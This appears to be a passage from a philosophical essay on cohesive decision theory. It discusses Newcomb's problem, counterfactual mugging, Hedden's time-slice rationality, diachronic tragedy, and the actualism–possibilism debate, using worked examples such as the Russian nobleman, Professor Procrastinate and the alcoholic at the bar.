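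An agent's first credences cannot come before her birth, so they do not help the causal theorist here. The ur-prior, which has no date and so cannot come after a prediction, does not help either. A causal theorist cares about what the plan would influence, and this depends on when its effects begin. Supposing that the agent follows a certain plan means supposing that something in the world is different, such as her acts or a disposition she acquired in childhood. If this difference comes after the DNA test, imaging leaves the prediction unchanged.

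A causal theorist who uses the ur-prior must therefore still decide when a plan begins to have effects. Greene's calculation for Newcomb's problem also depends on that date, because it uses the agent's initial credence that the prediction is still to come.

She could stipulate that supposing a plan includes supposing whatever DNA would lead the agent to follow it. But by the same reasoning, supposing that an agent never smokes would include supposing that the agent lacks the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. The causal version would then imply that the agent shouldn't smoke, the conclusion it is meant to avoid.

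Cooper and colleagues study another route, which needs no earlier standpoint. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, she may be unable to tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Suppose that she gives each possibility a credence of one half. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. Causal theory therefore values taking one box at

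0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both. They suggest that even without a literal simulation, an agent should perhaps identify with anything that she believes will act exactly as she does. This is easier to accept for a predictor that reproduces her reasoning than for a DNA test.

### Knowing the contents from the start

The evidential version depends on what the initial credences include, though it does not depend on timing in this way. Meacham considers an agent whose initial credences already include the contents of Newcomb's boxes. If she has always been certain that the box that could hold the million is empty, those credences make taking one box worth nothing and taking both worth $1,000. An evidential theorist who could bind herself would take both, and so would a follower of evidential cohesive theory.

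Such an agent ends up poor, but Meacham denies that this revives the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against her. He thinks the argument works against people who can see in advance that one choice would make them richer, but later make the other one. This agent never expects to get rich by taking one box.

A critic could compare the plans by objective chances instead of by the agent's expectations. If the predictor's method has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a committed one-boxer has much better prospects. Meacham replies that if the agent does not know these chances, the critic is merely exploiting her ignorance. If she knows them, her initial credences violate something like the Principal Principle, so it is no surprise that she does badly.

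Whether this reply works depends on what the initial credences are. If they are her ur-prior, she is certain of the contents without any evidence, which conflicts with what she knows about the chances. But if they are the first credences of a robot with a true report about the boxes in its memory, they need not violate the principle, which allows someone to be certain of the result of a chance process if they know how it turned out. The robot's only disadvantage is that it came into existence after the prediction. An evidential cohesive theorist who uses the ur-prior can ignore this difference and recommend taking one box.

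### Acting on what one now believes

Of the candidates, the ur-prior has the strongest claim to being non-arbitrary, but it is also the furthest from what the agent believes when she acts. Meacham reports that several people have objected that she should choose what seems reasonable by her current credences, but he thinks it is hard to turn this into a good argument. If "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility, the objection begs the question by assuming that standard decision theory is correct. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, a cohesive agent already does what is reasonable by her current credences, since they determine which part of the best plan applies to her.

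The objector may instead be asking why anyone should believe cohesive decision theory. Meacham answers that we are justified in accepting it to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice.

An agent who has lost Omega's toss can object to paying without appealing to expected utility. In every world she still considers possible, paying leaves her $100 poorer and gains her nothing. She can rely on the weaker principle that one should not give something up when one is certain that nothing of value will come with doing so, either alone or together with one's other acts. This principle does not settle how to weigh risks, and it does not rule out taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where an evidential theorist expects a million dollars to come with her choice.

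Defenders of cohesive theory have to reject this principle because it conflicts with their theory. That alone does not make the objection question-begging, because any valid argument against a theory has at least one premise that the theory's defenders must reject. The objection would beg the question if the principle appealed only to people who already accepted standard theory, but someone who has never heard of decision theory could find it compelling.

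Eve's refusals do not violate the principle, because together they keep her in Eden. Her case also does not need an earlier standpoint, since she learns nothing about apples or Eden between slices. Her current credences therefore rank complete plans just as her initial ones do, and a theory that ranked plans by current credences would also permit her to stop.

That theory would differ from cohesive theory when the agent learns something relevant. Under it, she should refuse Omega, and she should take both boxes once she has seen what is in them. Gretel would also be permitted to accept both of her bets and lose a dollar for certain. We therefore have to defend the use of initial credences with cases like these, in which the agent knows less at the earlier standpoint than at the later one, and learning how a coin landed does not corrupt her judgement in the way that hearing the Sirens' song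 would.

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, an essay about a related family of decision theories, draws a similar distinction. In some problems, deciding from an earlier point of view benefits the agent in her actual situation. In counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves, who she no longer believes exist. According to the essay, the claim that paying has a higher expected value therefore "depends entirely on one's prior".

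A cohesive theorist can reply that the agent's initial and current credences do not conflict, because she uses them for different purposes. She currently accepts that the coin landed tails, so she knows that the part of the plan about paying applies to her. She uses her initial credences to weigh the situations that the plan has to cover. If she used her current credences for this, she would give no weight to the situation in which her readiness to pay earns her $10,000.

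This explains why the plan is good to have, but she can accept that and still ask why she should carry it out. A commenter on Nesov's post answers that if you want to be the sort of person who pays in this situation, you had better pay when it arises. Parfit's reply to Gauthier, that a disposition can be good to have and still irrational to act on, applies here too. Wanting to be such a person in future also gives her a reason to commit now to paying in any later games. Standard theory can endorse that commitment, but a commitment about later games does not give her a reason to pay for a toss she has already lost.

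Since Meacham appeals to intuitive advice, our intuitions about the mugging are relevant evidence. Nesov admits that giving up the money seems absurd from the agent's position, although some commenters say they would pay without hesitation. Even if Omega asked for $9,900, the plan of paying would be worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 9,900 = $50, so the evidential version would still require the agent to pay.

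Another commenter makes paying seem more natural by replacing Omega with a friend. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. The agent is out, so her neighbour Bob buys one for her. It loses, and he asks her for his $100 back. Two readers say they would pay him. Others point out that she has a friendship with Bob to maintain, and that he might well have given her the prize even if she were not the sort of person who would repay him for a losing ticket. These differences give her reasons to repay Bob that she does not have with Omega.

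## Can rationality make demands across time at all?

If an earlier standpoint governs what an agent should do now, what is rational for her now must depend on something outside the present. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies this dependence. A *time-slice* is a person as she is at a single moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden says we should judge the relationship between two time-slices of one person much as we judge the relationship between two different people. On this view, when Eve reaches slice 11, she has no more duty to carry out her own earlier plan than a stranger's.

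Yet something seems to have gone wrong when an agent's own choices predictably leave her worse off. Hedden's account of such cases starts from what they have in common.

### A donation to each side

In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2015) compares these agents to a tragic hero who can foresee that his desires will ruin him. Hedden's doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), contains an earlier version of the argument. It defines a sequence of actions as tragic if, at all times, the agent prefers some other sequence that was possible for her. A *diachronic tragedy* occurs when she still prefers each action in the tragic sequence when the time comes to perform it.

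Satan's Apple is one example. A finite one adapts Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a binding contract now to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he makes both donations, their effects cancel out. The following numbers fit his preferences:

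| Outcome | Value to him at 20 | Value to him at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the left only | 10 | 0 |
| Gives nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Gives to both sides | 4 | 4 |
| Gives to the right only | 0 | 10 |

At 20, signing the contract improves the outcome by 4 whatever he does later, from 6 to 10 if he will keep the rest of his money and from 0 to 4 if he will give to the right. At 60, giving to the right improves the outcome by 4 whether or not he signed. He therefore makes both donations and gets 4 by either set of values, although he would have got 6 by making neither.

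In general, the agent faces two choices. At each, she prefers one act whatever she does at the other, but at both times she would rather do neither of these acts than both. Hedden points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two prisoners are the same person at different times.

### Two bets and an imprecise opinion

The nobleman's values change, but a tragedy can also occur when an agent's values stay the same and she learns nothing relevant. Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin, a person's opinion should be imprecise rather than a single number. They represent it by a set of probability functions, like a committee whose members each have precise credences. Adam Elga, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, showed in 2010 that such opinions can permit an agent to perform every act in a tragic sequence. Hedden calls this the main argument against the view.

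To see how, suppose that an agent's credences in a claim H range from 0.2 to 0.8. She is offered two bets, one after the other, and knows about both from the start:

| | H is true | H is false | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$12 | −$10 | −$5.60 | $7.60 |
| Second bet | −$10 | +$12 | $7.60 | −$5.60 |
| Both bets | +$2 | +$2 | $2 | $2 |

On a permissive rule, she may decline a bet if at least one function in her set gives it a negative expected value, so she may decline the first bet and then the second. If she declines both, she gets nothing, although accepting both would have earned her $2 whether or not H was true. This cannot happen to someone with a precise credence who accepts every bet of positive expected value, because the expected values of the two bets add up to $2, so at least one is positive.

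Cohesive theory assumes precise credences, but we could extend it to this agent by ruling out any plan that every function in her set ranks below another plan. This excludes the plan to decline both bets. But as in the button game, she must also consider only plans she has followed so far. Otherwise she could decline the first bet as part of a plan to accept only the second, and then decline the second as part of a plan to accept only the first.

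### What was the nobleman able to choose?

A critic who thinks tragic preferences are irrational needs an argument for this, because an attitude can do harm without being irrational. Hedden notes that people who overestimate their own talents tend to be happier and more successful, but this does not make an accurate view of one's talents irrational.

He constructs what he takes to be the critic's best argument. The nobleman ought to sign the contract and ought to give to the right at 60, but he ought not to do both. He cannot meet all three requirements, so whatever he does, he will have done something he ought not to have done. No perfectly rational agent could have preferences that put them in this position.

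Hedden rejects the third requirement. An agent can be required to do only what is among her options, and he argues that options must meet three conditions. She must be able to do the thing. She must also believe that she can do it and that it is completely under her control. Finally, her present beliefs and desires must determine what her options are.

Hedden's example is a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She could wade across, but she doubts it, and nobody would call her irrational for looking for another crossing. A second hiker has exactly the same beliefs and desires but is not strong enough to cross. It would be strange to say that rationality requires one of them to wade in and the other to go home, since they have the same reasons as far as either can tell. Hedden concludes that only decisions satisfy all three conditions. Each hiker can decide to cross, whether or not she would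 succeed.

The nobleman at 20 can also decide to sign the contract and to keep the rest of his money at 60. But the value of this decision depends on what he expects it to lead to. If he correctly believes that he will carry out whatever he decides, he is irrational to sign the contract and leave the later donation open. If he believes this but is wrong, he should decide on the whole plan at 20, and he may still rationally reconsider at 60 and give to the right. If he thinks that no decision he makes at 20 will affect what he does at 60, he should just sign. In the last two cases, he can complete the tragic sequence without making an irrational decision.

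The argument relies on a particular reading of "under your control", since Eve controls whether she stays in Eden over the full two minutes but not at any one moment. Hedden's third condition ties options to the agent's present state of mind, which rules out counting what the agent controls only over a longer period. His account of options therefore already contains much of the time-slice view.

Hedden does not conclude that all tragic preferences are rational. He suggests a different objection, inspired by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, to the circular preferences that money pumps exploit. Reasons support a preference for one thing over another only if there is more reason to desire the first. Since "more reason than" cannot be circular, reasons cannot support every preference in the circle. He doubts that any similar argument would count against Eve.

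### A wider excuse than the one from 2004

Arntzenius and colleagues rejected norms on sequences of choices because such norms could not motivate anyone. Hedden rejects them because no one, at any time, has a sequence of choices as an option.

The two positions differ most over finite cases. Arntzenius and colleagues objected to arguments from a sure loss only when the set of bets is infinite, whereas Hedden objects whenever the loss results from decisions at different times. His objection covers the argument that people who violate the Sure-Thing Principle can be led into a tragedy, so defenders of that principle would have to support it in some other way. Russell and Isaacs counted this against excusing agents who lack control over their later selves, but Hedden thinks it follows from a correct account of options.

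Hedden also mentions, without endorsing it, the view that rationality requires the ability to bind oneself, which would make Eve irrational because she lacks this ability. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this view, but Hedden thinks work by Bratman and others on the importance of carrying out one's intentions might support it.

Cohesive theory does not need norms on sequences. The greater threat to it is Hedden's general claim about what the requirements on a present choice can depend on.

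### The teletransporter and the road to Shangri La

Hedden divides time-slice rationality into two theses. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that the attitudes an agent ought to have at a time do not directly depend on her attitudes at other times. Her past can still matter indirectly, for instance through what she now remembers. The second, *Impartiality*, is that, in determining what attitudes she ought to have, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

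One argument for both theses comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman called Pre steps into a machine in New York that scans her body and vaporizes it, as exact duplicates of her appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has become one of them, both or neither. Hedden thinks we can ignore this dispute when we ask what the Los Angeles duplicate, Lefty, ought to believe, because we only need to know her evidence. Under conditionalization, however, she must update from her own earlier credences, so how the rule applies to her depends on whether she existed before the duplication.

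The first cohesive formula has the same difficulty if we take "initial credences" to mean the credences an agent started life with. Suppose that Pre learns that Omega's coin has landed tails and then enters the machine. Lefty appears with all of Pre's memories, and Omega asks her for $100. If Lefty is Pre, her first credences date from before the toss, and she should pay. If Lefty is a new person, her first credences already include the result, and she should refuse. She would then have to solve a problem in metaphysics before she could answer Omega, which is hard to believe.

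A second argument supports Synchronicity alone. Hedden holds that being rational means believing and behaving sensibly given one's perspective on the world, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental state. He uses Arntzenius's case in which a fair coin determines whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, then as she arrives the guardians will replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains.

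Suppose she goes by the mountains. On the way she can be certain of her route. Once she arrives, she would have the same apparent memory whichever way she had come, so it seems that her credence in the mountain route should fall to one half. But she has learned nothing new, so conditionalization requires her to remain certain. Hedden thinks ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. Someone who can no longer remember what she had for breakfast on a particular day should not stay certain that it was cereal.

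Meacham sets such cases aside, but a full theory of choice has to cover what the traveller should do in Shangri La. Under the first formula, her initial credences and utilities matter even if she has forgotten what they were.

### One prior for every time-slice

Hedden also needs to explain why people should not change their minds at random. He describes a physicist, Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, but scientists at a physics conference can rationally disagree about the same question. This contrast suggests that each person must keep her own beliefs stable.

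Hedden explains the contrast by noting that the scientists have different evidence, while Frank's evidence stays the same all day. He adopts an objective Bayesian view he calls Uniqueness, on which a person's total evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. In its simplest form, there is a single rational prior probability function P, and an agent whose total evidence is E should have credence P(H | E) in each claim H. If she then learns F and forgets nothing, her new credence should be P(H | E and F), which is also what conditionalization requires. Her beliefs stay stable because her evidence does, and she never has to consult her earlier credences.

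Many philosophers reject Uniqueness. They doubt that anything could single out one prior as correct, and they point out that reasonable jurors can disagree about the same evidence. Hedden replies that jurors bring different background information to a trial, and that falling short of ideal rationality need not make someone unreasonable. Where considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power conflict, he thinks a person's credences should be imprecise. Elga's bets target imprecise credences, so Hedden's answer to the argument from diachronic tragedy also protects his own theory of belief. He mentions an alternative time-slice defence of imprecise credences by Sarah Moss. *A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016) names her as another sympathizer with the time-slice project.

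Hedden must also answer the traditional argument for conditionalization, which is itself a tragedy involving bets. Suppose that an agent's credence in E is 0.5 and her credence in H conditional on E is 0.75, but that if she learns E, her credence in H will be 0.65. A bookie offers her bets 1 and 2 now, and bet 3 later if E turns out to be true:

| | E is false | E and H are true | E is true, H is false |
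|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Bet 2 | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Bet 3 | Not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero by her credences when it is offered. If the bookie adds a cent for accepting bets 1 and 2, and another for accepting bet 3, she will accept them all and lose nearly $5 for certain. Hedden compares her earlier and later selves to two prisoners who betray each other. The two selves have the same interests but different opinions about how to serve them, and he thinks that a bad joint result does not show that either is irrational.

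A follower of the first cohesive formula would also escape this loss without changing how she updates. If her initial credences are those she has before the first offer, then by those credences bet 3 is worth 0.75 × (−35) + 0.25 × 65 = −$10 if E is true, so her best plan is to accept the first two bets and decline the third. The sure loss therefore depends on her decision rule as well as how she updates, and she can avoid it without conditionalizing.

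### Norms for reasoning, not for moments

Podgorski accepts that a person's present state of mind may determine what she ought to believe now, but he denies that this rules out norms that apply across time. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because it occupies just one place at each instant. His mistake was to look for motion at an instant, when motion takes place over an interval. Likewise, nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at a single instant.

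Podgorski holds that some rational norms govern processes such as reasoning. He observes that a well-timed series of lightning strikes to the head could change a person's credences exactly as conditionalization requires. A norm on reasoning can distinguish such a change from one reached by thinking the matter through. He also argues that evidence at a moment cannot fully explain when it is rational to form a belief, because people take time to respond to evidence.

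This approach answers the teletransporter argument too. A process is a causal pattern of mental states, and Lefty's mental states depend causally on Pre's whether or not they are the same person. We can therefore assess a line of reasoning that began in New York and ended in Los Angeles without deciding whether Lefty is Pre.

Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that Podgorski's examples are unconvincing, but concedes that his general challenge might justify recognizing requirements on reasoning, provided they derive from more fundamental requirements that apply at single moments. The dispute depends partly on how strong Synchronicity is meant to be. The version above concerns only the attitudes an agent should have at a given time. *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's critical review of Hedden's book, quotes a stronger version, that "All requirements of rationality are synchronic."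 This would exclude fundamental norms on processes, but the argument about an agent's present perspective supports only the weaker version.

The appeal to personal identity has another weakness. Contradictory beliefs are irrational when one agent holds both, but not when two agents hold one each, and Hedden acknowledges in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* that it can be unclear how many agents there are at a given time. He proposes that there are far more than we might have thought. But if a norm against contradiction can hold despite puzzles about who counts as one agent, such puzzles are not enough to refute a norm across time.

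Podgorski discusses belief, but a similar norm could apply to choice. For example, it might forbid an agent to reopen a settled question when she has learned nothing new. Eve would violate this norm if she planned to stop at ten slices and then reconsidered at slice 11. The norm would help the resolute chooser, who has made a plan. It would not help a cohesive theorist who thinks an agent should pay Omega even if she first hears of the game after the toss, because that agent has not deliberated about the game before. It also does not support the first cohesive formula, which ties an agent's present act to credences she may have had decades ago, with no reasoning in between.

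### Which cohesive rule can a time-slice theorist accept?

Read literally, the first formula violates Synchronicity, because it uses an agent's past credences and utilities. Using the ur-prior removes part of the conflict if Uniqueness is true, because the ur-prior is then the same for everyone at every time and so is not a fact about anyone's past. But the formula still uses the agent's initial utilities, which are facts about her past.

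The second formula uses an agent's current utilities and her current opinions about what her initial credences were. It therefore satisfies Synchronicity, but if "initial credences" means the ones she started life with, it still conflicts with Impartiality. The robot in the earlier example should pay Omega until it sees a certificate proving that the engineer switched it on after the toss, but a certificate about a different robot would have made no difference. The formula gives the robot's beliefs about its own past attitudes a special role. Hedden states Impartiality as a thesis about attitudes, but his reasons for it apply equally to decisions.

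Only the second formula with the ur-prior satisfies both theses. A time-slice theorist who accepts Uniqueness cannot object that no such prior exists, since she already uses it to determine what people should believe. Under this version of cohesive theory, she would also use it to rank plans.

### What the compatible version gives up

This version does not prevent tragedies that result from changing values. At 20, the nobleman's best plan by his current utilities is to give only to the left, so he signs the contract. At 60, his best plan is to give only to the right, so he makes the second donation too. Under the first formula, he would still act on his youthful values at 60 and give only to the left. That avoids the waste, but by his later values it is worth 0, less than giving to both sides. Neither formula leads him to keep his money, although at both ages he prefers this to the double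 donation.

An agent's values can also shift in a more ordinary way, because most people care more about future pain than past pain. Hedden describes a case by Tom Dougherty in which a coin toss has determined which of two courses of treatment a patient will get. The early course is four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. The late course is three hours on Thursday only. She will not remember whether she had surgery on Tuesday. She is risk averse, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to reduce the gap between the best and worst cases.

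She can take one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, both of which affect the length of Thursday's surgery. The Monday pill shortens it by 29 minutes on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes on the late course. The Wednesday pill lengthens it by 30 minutes on the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes on the late course. The table gives the minutes of pain still ahead of her on each day, with the early course first:

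| Plan | As seen on Monday | As seen on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pill | 300 or 180 | 60 or 180 |
| Monday pill only | 271 or 211 | 31 or 211 |
| Wednesday pill only | 330 or 150 | 90 or 150 |
| Both pills | 301 or 181 | 61 or 181 |

On Monday, taking only the Monday pill leaves the smallest gap. By Wednesday, Tuesday's pain no longer matters to her, and taking only the Wednesday pill leaves the smallest gap. If she ranks plans by her current utilities each day, she takes both pills and guarantees herself an extra minute of pain.

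Eve's values do not change, so this version still permits her to stop. It cannot require her to keep to a number of slices on the grounds that she chose it earlier, since her present duty would then depend on her past. Each of her time-slices could separately follow the good-enough plan with the fewest slices, but her utilities give none of them a reason to use that rule.

Hedden's view poses a larger problem for the argument for cohesive theory. Meacham treats Eve's ruin as evidence against standard decision theory. If Hedden is right, a series of faultless decisions can end in ruin, just as two prisoners' decisions can, so Eve's ruin is not evidence that the rule is faulty. A time-slice theorist can still compare the two rules by their verdicts on single decisions. She can also apply the test of self-recommendation, because an agent can notice at a single moment that her rule fails it.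 But Hedden could answer that the agent's later acts are not among her present options, so her rule is not inconsistent about anything she can decide now.

Time-slice rationality therefore does not settle whether to pay Omega. The agent's present state of mind includes her knowledge that the coin landed tails, and it may also include standards by which she would have given heads a credence of one half. Synchronicity allows her decision to depend on either. It excludes keeping faith with the person she was before the toss as a reason to pay, though that may be what first made paying seem attractive.

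## What if the agent will not keep to the plan?

An agent can know which plan is best and that she will probably break it. Meacham's formula doesn't account for this, because it scores each plan assuming she follows it at every step.

The result is awkward for the alcoholic mentioned earlier, who likes her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. The following numbers fit her case:

| Outcome | Utility |
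|---|---|
| Goes and doesn't drink | 10 |
| Stays at home | 6 |
| Goes and drinks | −20 |

Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that she will drink if she goes. Under standard decision theory, going is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14 and staying at home is worth 6, so she should stay at home. She should go only if her credence in drinking is below about 0.13. Under cohesive theory she should go, because the plan of going and not drinking scores 10 and the plan of staying at home scores 6. These scores don't depend on how likely she is to drink or how bad drinking would be, so the plan of going and not drinking would still score 10 even if a single drink would kill her.

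A defender can point out that the alcoholic ends up drinking only by disobeying the rule, which also requires her to refuse the drink at the bar. By contrast, Eve, in Satan's Apple, ruins herself by obeying standard theory. But when the alcoholic decides whether to leave the house, she already expects to disobey the rule later. If she follows its advice to go out but ignores its advice to refuse the drink, she does worse than if she had ignored both and stayed at home.

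The trouble arises only for people who cannot bind themselves, since going would be best if she could bind herself not to drink. But Meacham cannot use this as a defense either, because he rejects the Binding Principle. He has to count the result against his own theory, and he does list it among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

A more cautious plan, such as staying at home whenever she expects to drink, still scores only 6 in her situation. Staying at home is worthwhile because it prevents her from drinking, but the score for going and abstaining already assumes that she won't drink.

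### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers disagree about cases with the same structure. In the best-known one, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone else will write a worse one. If he accepts and writes nothing, there will be no review, which is the worst outcome. He is free to write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version of the case to a 1978 essay by Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith.

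*Actualists* evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, including what she would then freely do. They think Procrastinate ought to decline. *Possibilists* say that an agent ought to perform an act if it belongs to the best course of action she could carry out over the rest of her life. They think Procrastinate ought to accept, since he could accept and write the review.

The alcoholic's case has the three features by which PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* defines the dispute. She could do the thing well, do it badly or not do it at all. Doing it well is best, not doing it is second best, and doing it badly is worst. If she does it, she will do it badly, or at least she expects to.

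Cohesive decision theory is possibilist, since it selects an act because it belongs to the best complete plan and ignores the chance that the agent will abandon that plan. Standard decision theory uses her credences about what she will do later, which makes it actualist.

However, a possibilist need not accept the rest of Meacham's theory. A possibilist ranks the courses of action still open to the agent, and can do so using everything the agent now knows. A possibilist who has learned that Omega's coin landed tails can therefore keep her $100. Meacham combines the idea that the agent should rank plans from an earlier standpoint with the separate idea that she should assume she will carry them out. One could accept the first idea without the second.

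### Should a foreseen failing count?

Actualists can object that possibilism gives the wrong answer when the stakes are high. It implies that Procrastinate ought to accept the review even though he won't write it, no matter how terrible the consequences of accepting will be.

Their argument is especially strong when only the agent's own interests are involved. The Encyclopedia describes Christopher Woodard's example of Smith, a nervous flyer who would benefit from a trip but will not board the plane if he buys a ticket. His failure to board seems clearly relevant to whether he should buy one. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, observes that managing oneself is a basic part of practical reasoning. Someone who often overeats should not keep junk food in the house, even if keeping it and exercising self-control would bring a greater benefit, such as more visits from friends.

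Possibilists reply by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. Smith ought to buy the ticket and board, but given that he will not board, he ought not to buy it. They also deny that good advice always tells a person what he ought to do. Fred Feldman imagines that hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what he is told. We should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. A friend of the alcoholic could advise her to stay at home without believing that she ought to. This reply is less helpful when the alcoholic advises herself, because she has to act on her own conclusion.

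The best argument for possibilism is that people should not escape an obligation merely because they are going to violate it. Baker adapts a case from Jennie Louise in which Sarah is at a power plant during an emergency. She can save everyone by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. She is free to hold on, but if she tried, she would let go out of fear and run, and everyone would die. If she instead presses an alarm button and leaves, half the people will survive. She cannot justify letting half her colleagues die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die. Whether she holds the lever is up to her, so Baker thinks she misdescribes her situation if she treats holding on as a gamble.

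Baker finds both arguments successful and concludes that our moral commitments are inconsistent. But much of what makes Sarah's case persuasive is her obligation to others. The alcoholic has no obligation to anyone to go to the bar, and Meacham presents decision theory as an account of prudence. The Encyclopedia reports that intuitions about prudential cases are at least mixed, and that the possibilist Michael Zimmerman treats them like moral cases because the agent has the same control in both. Still, if the alcoholic has good evidence that she will drink, staying at home does not seem imprudent.

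Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, try to keep part of each view. They hold that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write the review. He cannot do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought. If he said yes and wrote the review, it would be false that he would fail to write it after saying yes, so he would have had no obligation to say no. Likewise, the alcoholic ought to stay at home if the question is whether to go, and ought to go and abstain if the question is how to spend the whole evening. Cohesive theory answers only the second question, and infers from that answer that she should go.

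### Forgetting what the plan was based on

Forgetting, as well as weakness, can keep an agent from following her plan. Meacham's agent, for example, will forget that a coin landed heads. Suppose that tomorrow she must call heads or tails, winning $10 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. For $1, she can write the result down today.

Cohesive theory handles this case well if her initial credence in heads is one half. The plan of writing the result down and calling it tomorrow is worth $9. Without a note, her credences tomorrow will be the same whichever way the coin landed, so a plan has to prescribe the same call in both cases, and either call is worth nothing on average. She should therefore write the note. Forgetting limits which plans exist, so the formula accounts for it without needing a prediction of any lapse.

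The theory does worse if the agent's initial credences already include the result, like those of a robot that starts out with it in memory. By those credences, calling heads without a note is worth $10, a dollar more than the best plan with one, so the robot should save the dollar and not write a note. Tomorrow, under the first cohesive formula, the robot should still call heads, but it will have no way of working this out. Under the second formula, it will average over what its initial credences might have been and find the two calls equally good. If it guesses, it will win nothing on average, though a note would have guaranteed it $9. This is another reason for using the ur-prior, which contains no information that the agent could later forget.

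### A plan that later values will defeat

No choice of credences solves the problem of changing values. Meacham's agent now values happiness but will come to value only money. Suppose she can either work for a charity or go into finance. By her present values, working for the charity is worth 60. Going into finance is worth 100 if she later gives her fortune away, but −20 if she keeps it, because she will have made it at other people's expense.

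Under standard theory, she predicts that she would keep the money if she went into finance, so she works for the charity. Under both cohesive formulas, she should go into finance, because the plan to earn the money and give it away has the highest score. The formulas differ only once her values have changed. The first uses her initial utilities, so under it she should still give the money away. But by then she will no longer care about the people it would help, and if she expects to ignore the rule, she is in the same position as the alcoholic.

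Under the second formula, which uses her current utilities, she should keep the money. She then gets the worst result by her original values while following the rule throughout. In McClennen's terms, she is a myopic chooser. The second formula is also the formula that a time-slice theorist can accept, so compatibility with that view has a further drawback. The Russian nobleman wasted his money under standard theory too, but in her case standard theory would have prevented the loss.

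### A small chance of slipping at every slice

Eve's values do not change and she forgets nothing, but Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even a tiny chance of weakness is enough to ruin her. Suppose she resolves to take ten slices and refuse the rest. At each later slice there is a chance of 0.0000001, or one in ten million, that she takes it anyway, and these chances are independent of one another. The probability that she refuses the next N slices is then

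(1 − 0.0000001)ᴺ

This is about 0.37 for ten million slices and less than 0.0001 for a hundred million. It approaches zero as N grows, so with probability 1 she slips at some point. The same calculation applies after each slip, so with probability 1 she takes infinitely many slices and loses Eden.

So binding helps her only if it is extremely robust, and its robustness depends on how the failures are distributed. If a lock has a one-in-a-million chance of failing completely and otherwise holds for ever, Eve stays in Eden with a probability of 0.999999. If it has a constant, independent chance of failing at each slice, she is sure to be expelled, even if that chance is far smaller than one in a million. She would also be fairly safe if refusing became easier with practice. If the chance of a slip started at one in ten million and halved each time, the chance that she ever slipped would be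 at most two in ten million.

Dreier's point applies to cohesive theory as well. Meacham's test of self-recommendation covers agents who have a negligible credence that they will deviate from their rule. A negligible chance of deviating at each slice does not meet this condition when there are infinitely many slices. If Eve's initial credences match these chances, she gives zero credence to following any plan that stops after finitely many slices. The usual ratio then leaves her credences conditional on such a plan undefined, so the evidential formula cannot score it. The causal formula can still score the plan by imaging, at about 0.999, but she will not get that result by trying to follow it.

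### Ranking plans by the results of trying

The obvious repair is to change what the formula supposes. Instead of supposing that the agent follows a plan, we suppose that she tries to:

TryEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : she tries to follow CS) · iu(wᵢ)

The alcoholic now gets better advice. Her ur-prior contains no information about her drinking, but a plan can depend on her record, just as the walker's plan depended on the forecast. If people with a record like hers usually fail when they try to abstain at a bar, the best plan to try includes staying at home if she has such a record.

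"Trying" has to include making a decision. If she would drink after wandering into the bar undecided, but would abstain if she had firmly decided to beforehand, then she should make that decision and go. This is close to a middle position that the Encyclopedia calls securitism, which roughly considers only the courses of action that an agent would carry out if she now had the right intentions and attitudes. It also resembles Hedden's view that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now. Critics object that securitism still excuses people whose vices would persist whatever they resolved to do, and the repaired rule has the same drawback.

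The repair preserves some of cohesive theory's distinctive advice. For example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem with visible contents might try to leave the $1,000 behind but give in half the time. If the predictor is almost perfect and also foresees whether she will give in, trying is worth about 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $500,500. Planning to take both boxes is worth only about $1,000, so she should still try to take one box, whatever she sees.

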